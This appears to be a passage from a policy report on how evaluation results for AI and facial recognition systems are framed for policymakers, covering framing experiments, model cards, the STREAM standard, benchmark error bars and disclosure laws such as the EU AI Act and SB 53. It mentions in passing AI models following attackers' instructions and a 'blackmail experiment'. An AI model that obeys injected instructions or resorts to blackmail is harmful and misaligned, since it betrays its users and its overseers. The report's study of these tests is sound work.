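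The wording of the main result mattered far more. When the table gave a large effect as a percentage change instead of in percentage points, participants were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend the program. In the eviction example, a fall from 6 to 4.5 percent can be reported as a drop of 1.5 percentage points or of 25 percent. An agency makes the same choice when it reports that one AI model is "12 times" as likely as another to follow an attacker's instructions.

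Only 0.7 percent of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and one participant in 40 held elected office. The programs were imaginary, and officials might read more carefully before spending real money. Still, this is the most direct evidence on public officials, and it suggests that printing a caveat in a clear table is not enough to make officials use it.

### Ranges and cautious words

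Experts often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Some participants read about tigers in India or global temperatures instead. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

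| | Number alone | Number with a range | Number with a verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Trust in those who wrote the report | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The hedge reduced trust in the number by a full point, while the small drop with the range was not significant. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number, but only about a quarter as much as the hedge, and the range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The comparison slightly disadvantages the hedge, because only the range showed how far off the number might be.

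In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9 percent, and others added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range noticed the uncertainty and trusted the number and the statisticians as much as those who saw only the single figure. Adding just the word "estimated" had no clear effect, so an official who does only that does little to convey the uncertainty.

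Readers noticed that there was a range but not how wide it was. Van der Bles and colleagues halved the range around an unemployment figure for some people and doubled it for others, and both groups thought the figure was about equally uncertain. Policymakers in development aid similarly neglected confidence intervals. Writers who give a very wide range may therefore also need to say that it is wide.

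Words also mean different things to different readers. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 percent. But the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people who read the panel's sentences took terms like this to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the word reduced the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* could have printed a range next to "reliably".

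Apart from Budescu's work, these experiments mostly measured how uncertain a number seemed and whether people trusted it. They give officials little reason to leave out a range, but they don't show that a range leads to better decisions.

### Doing the arithmetic for policymakers

Toma and Bell (2022) tested funding decisions in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies took part. Participants read about six invented programs, including how many people each program reached and how long its effects lasted, and then stated the highest cost at which they would support funding each one.

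Toma and Bell measured the elasticity of these valuations with respect to a program's impact. With an elasticity of 1, a program with twice the impact is worth twice as much to the policymaker. The elasticity was only 0.33, so doubling the impact multiplied the valuation by 2 to the power of 0.33, an increase of just 26 percent.

The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that two simple aids made policymakers' valuations of programs more sensitive to impact. Showing two programs side by side raised the elasticity of valuation with respect to impact by 0.26, to 0.59, which means that doubling the impact raised the valuation by about 51 percent. A calculator that converted a program's total cost into a yearly cost per person affected raised the elasticity by 0.20, using only numbers already on the screen. Members of the public started from a lower elasticity, 0.21,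 and the aids raised it by similar amounts.

A low elasticity is not always a mistake, because a policymaker may value a program for reasons other than its size. But those reasons cannot explain why policymakers gave different valuations when they saw the same facts presented more clearly. Some of them must have found the arithmetic too hard or too slow.

An equivalent calculator for facial recognition would take the two error rates and a local base rate and return the number of correct and false alerts. A side-by-side display would suit an agency choosing between two products if both tests used the same photos and watchlist size. Otherwise, it would encourage an invalid comparison.

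### What readers pass on

None of these experiments asked people to repeat a natural frequency, a fact box or a range to someone else. The least studied of the three outcomes therefore appears to be whether people keep a caveat when they pass information on. The experiments that passed information from person to person used ordinary articles and did not compare formats.

The nearest evidence is a memory test in which Brick and colleagues questioned participants again after about six weeks, without showing them the facts. Participants who had read the fact box answered 30 percent of the questions correctly, and those who had read the text answered 28 percent. Four questions asked for an exact number, and participants in both groups got an average of about 0.1 of these right. An MP who speaks from memory will probably forget the numbers, whatever format the briefing used.

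However, politicians often speak from notes, and the trial of press releases suggested that journalists use caveats already in the text they are given. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could give parliamentary staff the same result as a percentage, a natural frequency or a fact box, ask each for a two-sentence briefing, and count how many briefings still included the base rate.

### The camera result rewritten

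In the invented example of a police camera, a system that is "99.9 percent accurate" scans 100,000 people. As a natural frequency, the result is:

> Of 100,000 people who walk past the camera, 20 are on the watchlist. The system flags 18 of them and about 100 people who are not on the list.

A reader can work out the base rate, both error rates and the precision from these two sentences. The sentences leave out the threshold and the subgroup errors, which a fact box has room for. The fact box below uses the version of this example in which a tenth of the crowd belongs to a group with more false alerts.

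| Question | Result per 100,000 people scanned |
|---|---|
| How many are on the watchlist? | 20 |
| How many of those does the system flag? | 18, so it misses 2 |
| How many others does it flag? | About 100, so 18 of 118 alerts are right |
| Is the risk equal for everyone? | No: 55 false alerts per 10,000 people in one group, 5 per 10,000 among the rest |
| What if the police lower the threshold? | About 20 right alerts and 1,000 wrong ones |

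A box for a real system would also need to include how many people were in the test and how many errors the system made, so that nobody mistakes the 100,000 for the sample size.

Speakers could still quote selectively. A supporter of the cameras could quote the second row, and a critic could turn the third into "100 of 118 alerts were wrong". Both would be accurate. The last two rows are the easiest to drop because the others make sense without them. The natural frequency is harder to shorten, but a speaker who stops after "flags 18 of them" leaves out all the false alerts.

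A shorter version, "of 118 people flagged, 18 were on the watchlist", leaves less to cut. It gives the precision but omits the base rate and the two people the system missed. It may be the best compromise for a speech, since listeners at least learn how often the police would stop the right person.

The London Assembly's motion copied the police commissioner's figures almost word for word, which suggests that how such figures are presented matters. Using his force's annual report, he could have said that the cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and flagged 2,077, and that ten of those alerts were false, and the Assembly might have copied that just as readily.

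## Reporting standards and disclosure laws for AI evaluations

When the London Assembly repeated the police commissioner's figures, it relied on whichever numbers he chose to give. Testing standards, documentation templates and disclosure laws can limit that choice by specifying what testers and developers must report.

### Facial recognition tests and deployment records

Facial recognition has the most settled rules. NIST takes its error rate definitions from ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for biometric testing, whose current edition dates from 2021. The standard counts false positives as a share of searches for people who are not in the database, and false negatives as a share of searches for people who are. It thus specifies the denominator, which was missing from the public argument over London's 0.1 and 81 percent figures.

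NIST publishes report cards on individual algorithms and a leaderboard that compares them. The leaderboard has separate tables for searches with a threshold, which suit automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, and searches without one, which suit police investigations. Its demographic tables give both error rates for women and men born in each of four regions. They don't include age, although people in their twenties had the most false matches in the British tests of NEC's and Cognitec's software.

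A newer part of the standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, requires testers to summarize the differences between groups. One of its measures divides the highest group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If seven groups have a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and the eighth has 1 percent, the result is about 7.5. It would be the same if every rate were ten times lower, so readers also need the rates themselves. If one group has no errors, as can happen in a small test, the geometric mean is zero and the measure is undefined without some adjustment. For example, White participants had no false matches in Mansfield's street test at a threshold of 0.6.

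British operators of live facial recognition publish tables of its use. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, on the UK government's website, covers cameras at the port of Holyhead in Wales. Each of its 18 entries lists the number of cameras, the watchlist size, the threshold, the number of faces seen, the correct and incorrect alerts, and the arrests or other outcomes. The Metropolitan Police and other forces publish similar tables.

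The Holyhead cameras scanned 10,264 faces and raised two alerts, both recorded as correct. Readers can use counts like these to calculate both the error rate that police prefer to quote and the one that critics have used. By the rule of three, the absence of false alerts shows only that the false alert rate was probably below about 1 in 3,400 faces scanned.

The table has no column for demographic groups or for wanted people the cameras missed. It also omits the software's name, so the threshold of 0.64 is hard to interpret. Two entries list an intervention and an arrest or other outcome but no alert, and the table gives no explanation.

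### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document to accompany every trained AI model. Gebru, one of its authors, had also co-written *Gender Shades*, and the template reflects that study's criticism of single performance figures. A card has fields for the model's intended uses, its decision threshold and the reason for choosing it, confidence intervals, and results for groups and combinations of groups. For systems that sort cases into classes, the paper recommended reporting the false positive and false negative rates, and the shares of alerts and of cleared cases that are wrong. Ideally, a digital card would include a slider that let readers move the threshold and see how the error rates change.

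"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives the example of a model that detects smiles in photos. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall score would not have shown.

Many developers published model cards that left out most of the intended contents. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined about 75,000 models that developers had shared on Hugging Face by October 2022. Fewer than half had a model card. Of the 32,111 cards, 74 percent described the model's training, but only 17 percent had a section on limitations and 15 percent had one on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 47 percent covered evaluation. The evaluation sections usually gave averages over a whole test set, so readers rarely saw the subgroup errors that model cards were meant to reveal.

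The cards are also hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 cards, including 97 names for information about how to use a model.

Researchers have since scored developers' documents, with very different results. Mamirov and colleagues had AI models rate public documentation, and several leading developers, including Anthropic, reached about 80 percent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 points out of 100, with IBM far ahead at 95. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave 12 companies a median of 18 percent, and Anthropic had the highest score at 34 percent. These figures are compatible because Mamirov and colleagues checked whether documents covered a list of topics, while Stelling and colleagues compared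 companies' safety policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A speaker who quoted only "80 percent" or "34 percent" would omit the test conditions behind the figure.

### STREAM and three company reports

Developers of frontier models publish much longer documents, called model reports or system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for one part of them, the benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM has 28 criteria. A report should give, among other things:

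- the number of questions, with an example question and answer
- the exact version of the model and the safety measures active during the test
- the method of grading
- the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty
- how well human experts did, or another suitable comparison
- the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the developer chose them before the test

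The last item is the closest equivalent to a threshold in facial recognition. A score of 58 percent on a virology test means little to a minister who does not know that the developer would have been concerned at 60 percent.

STREAM also requires the information to be in the model report itself, which directly addresses the problem of caveats disappearing between documents. If the human experts' score appears only in the academic paper that introduced the benchmark, the report fails that criterion. But STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for candidly describing a poor test.

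Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report included an example question or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed its conclusions. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19.

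One study shows how a scoring choice can change a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a multiple-choice test of solving problems in virology laboratories, using a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. The easier format had apparently hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI was not concealing anything, since it had disclosed the format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But readers of OpenAI's report could not have known that the format mattered.

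Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

The companies published all three reports before STREAM existed, so the study shows how they reported without it, not whether they later complied. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write STREAM. They chose companies that were among the most open, which suggests the rest of the industry was reporting less.

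### Error bars and item-level results

A benchmark score has a margin of error because its questions are a sample of all those the tester could have asked. With *n* independent questions and a score of *p*,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and the 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. A model that answers 80 percent of GPQA's 448 science questions correctly has an interval from about 76 to 84 percent. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with only 33 questions. A score near 50 percent on a test of that size has a margin of 17 percentage points either way.

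The interval applies to a claim about science questions of this kind in general. If the claim is only about those 448 questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. Evaluators often don't say which claim they are making. In a February 2026 report, AI 800-3, NIST recommended statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate how hard each question is.

Comparing two models requires knowing how many questions they answered differently, as well as an error bar on each total. Suppose model A gets 358 of the 448 questions right (80 percent) and model B gets 372 (83 percent). If they differ on only 20 questions, with B right on 17 and A on 3, that is good evidence that B is better, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.3 percent of the time. If they differ on 150 questions, with B right on 82 and A on 68, the evidence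 is weak, because equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29 percent of the time.

To tell these cases apart, a reader needs each model's result on every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish these results by default, along with the questions, answers and test conditions. The paper presents OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models, to show that this is feasible.

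ProPublica published its COMPAS data case by case, which let an outsider find the reoffenders it had wrongly kept in the data and correct the base rate. AI developers can allow similar checks by releasing the result for every test question. Releasing the text of only a few questions reduces the risk that the test ends up in a model's training data and stops being fair.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers gave none of these settings, and the outsiders gave 17 percent on average. Most of the missing settings, such as the maximum length of an answer, would mean nothing to a legislator, but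 an independent expert needs them to check the number for the legislator. For 98 percent of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In about half of 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent limit.

Academic papers have similar gaps. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that only 18 percent of 4,757 results came with the date of the test, although companies often update a model without changing its name.

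Official guidance is voluntary and still incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requested comments by the end of March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes attacks on a model's safeguards and tests of AI agents, so it would not cover METR's time horizons or the blackmail experiment. In August, NIST invited comments on another draft, AI 200-2, from both writers and users of evaluation reports. Its examples of users included business decision-makers and procurement specialists, but not legislators.

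Stanford HAI wrote three questions for legislators, about what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. It adds five checks for the third question, which cover whether the test includes all relevant cases, agrees with an established measure, measures the intended skill and carries over to other settings, and what consequences follow from using the result. Stanford HAI also wants developers to state, before a system goes into use in fields such as healthcare, which claims their tests are meant to support. A legislator can ask the three questions without knowing statistics, but the answers depend on what the developer has published.

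### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to disclose accuracy. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which include facial recognition at a distance and some tools that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. Article 15 requires the developer to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups of people.

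Neither article names a metric, so Durham's HART could have been declared 98 percent accurate as long as the instructions explained what the figure measured. Virginia's 98 percent rule at least specified one error rate. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may later narrow the choice of metric. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, most of whom work for the Commission's research center, reviewed about 110 studies of problems with benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and concluded that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models.

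The declaration goes to whoever uses the system, such as a police force. Developers must normally add their instructions to a public EU database, but the Act exempts systems for law enforcement and border control. Legislators may therefore have to ask the police for police software's accuracy figures. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as policing and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

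The EU AI Act has separate, stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Stanford HAI wrote that Article 51 already uses benchmark performance to classify risk. Article 51 does mention benchmarks, but the only number in it is an amount of computing power used in training, so no particular test score brings a model under the stricter rules.

Developers can show they comply with those rules by signing the EU's code of practice. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report that gives all relevant test results and explains how they ran and scored each test, how they got the best performance out of the model, and, where applicable, how it compared with people. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, to guard against showing only flattering examples. These demands resemble STREAM's, but the public gets at most a summary,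 and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The underlying duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't require any particular test, error rate or confidence interval, but it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could cover a figure published without an essential caveat.

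According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. They found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and define limits with words such as "severe". This vague wording makes it harder for the state to prove that a company broke its framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the trade publication The Paypers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the text closer to California's law, which has no such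 rule.

The table compares these formats. "Yes" means that a format requires the information or has a place for it, though reporters may not always supply it. "N/a" means that error rates do not apply to tests of a general-purpose model's capabilities.

| | Threshold | False positives | Subgroup errors | Base rate | Uncertainty | Test conditions | Scoring choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
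| NIST leaderboard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holyhead table | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Model cards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| STREAM | Yes | n/a | n/a | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No | When appropriate | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| EU code, model reports | Yes | n/a | n/a | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer's own | n/a | n/a | No | No | No | No |

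Model cards cover the most fields but are voluntary, while the binding laws require the least detail. Almost all of these standards and laws omit the base rate. Laboratories cannot know the base rate on a particular street, but they could report the precision for several plausible ones. If a camera catches 90 percent of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of others, its precision is 8 percent when 1 passer-by in 10,000 is wanted and 47 percent when 1 in 1,000 is. A police force could then use the figure for the base rate closest to its own.

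### Cost, secrecy and length

Writing such reports takes fairly little work, although developers may object that it takes too much. One of Liang's co-authors wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of STREAM's criteria, and they provide a three-page template. Testing takes far more work because each demographic group needs enough trials of its own, so a rule that requires developers to report subgroup errors mainly requires them to run larger tests.

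The case for secrecy is stronger where details could help an attacker. A sample question about modifying a virus, for example, might be dangerous to publish. STREAM allows developers to black out the sensitive parts or to show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which confirms in the report what it has seen. SB 53 also permits redactions, but developers must describe and justify them as far as security allows.

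Few of the caveats that legislators need would be dangerous to disclose. An error bar or the number of test questions reveals nothing about weapons. The Home Office and police chiefs would not disclose the threshold for Britain's national face database, but knowing it would hardly help a criminal avoid recognition. The same is true of the threshold for live cameras, which the Holyhead table gives in every row.

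More disclosure also makes reports longer, and Anthropic's report on Claude 4 already exceeds 100 pages. Reuel and colleagues tried to solve this by showing the same record in two ways. Researchers can see every setting, while policymakers get a plain-language summary with three fixed fields: what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is intended for. In interviews, all the policy specialists had said that policymakers have little time and need clear takeaways. One drawback is that an AI model compiles the benchmark descriptions from published documents. Automated checks compare the descriptions with the sources, but AI summaries have often left out such caveats.

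No reporting format prevents selective quotation. A supporter of the cameras could accurately report from the Holyhead table that every alert was correct, and a critic that the cameras scanned more than 5,000 people for each alert. A complete table lets an opponent find the omitted figure within minutes, whereas ProPublica needed a public records request to test COMPAS. California's ban on misleading statements applies to developers, not to politicians or campaigners.

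### Who approves the summary

If legislators read only the summary, it matters a lot who controls its wording. The UN's climate panel has an unusually strict procedure in which delegates from member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists who wrote the full report attend and can reject wording that the report does not support. Under such a procedure, Mansfield could have objected to POST's statement that the police software showed "no difference in performance" between groups.

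Line-by-line approval can also remove accurate information. At a 2014 session in Berlin, governments cut charts showing emissions by country income group from a summary, though the charts remained in the full report. Agreement on a phrase also doesn't ensure that readers understand it, as Budescu's studies of "very likely" showed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives governments less power over its content. More than 100 experts contributed, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. This meant that no government could delete an awkward finding, and that the writers could use "reliably" to describe an 80 percent success rate without anyone else's agreement.

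The climate panel works on a full report for years, then holds an approval session that usually lasts a week or two. AI changes too fast for the same schedule. At the doubling time METR estimated in November 2026, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, so a summary that took a year to prepare would describe much weaker models than those in use.

A quicker reform would be to let the tester approve any official summary of a test. The Home Office wrote its own summary of the police database test and left out the false positive rate. With the power to approve that summary, the National Physical Laboratory could have insisted on including the rate. This power would not have changed Philp's speech or Hanson's answer in the Lords, because no outside expert checks politicians' statements before they make them in a debate.
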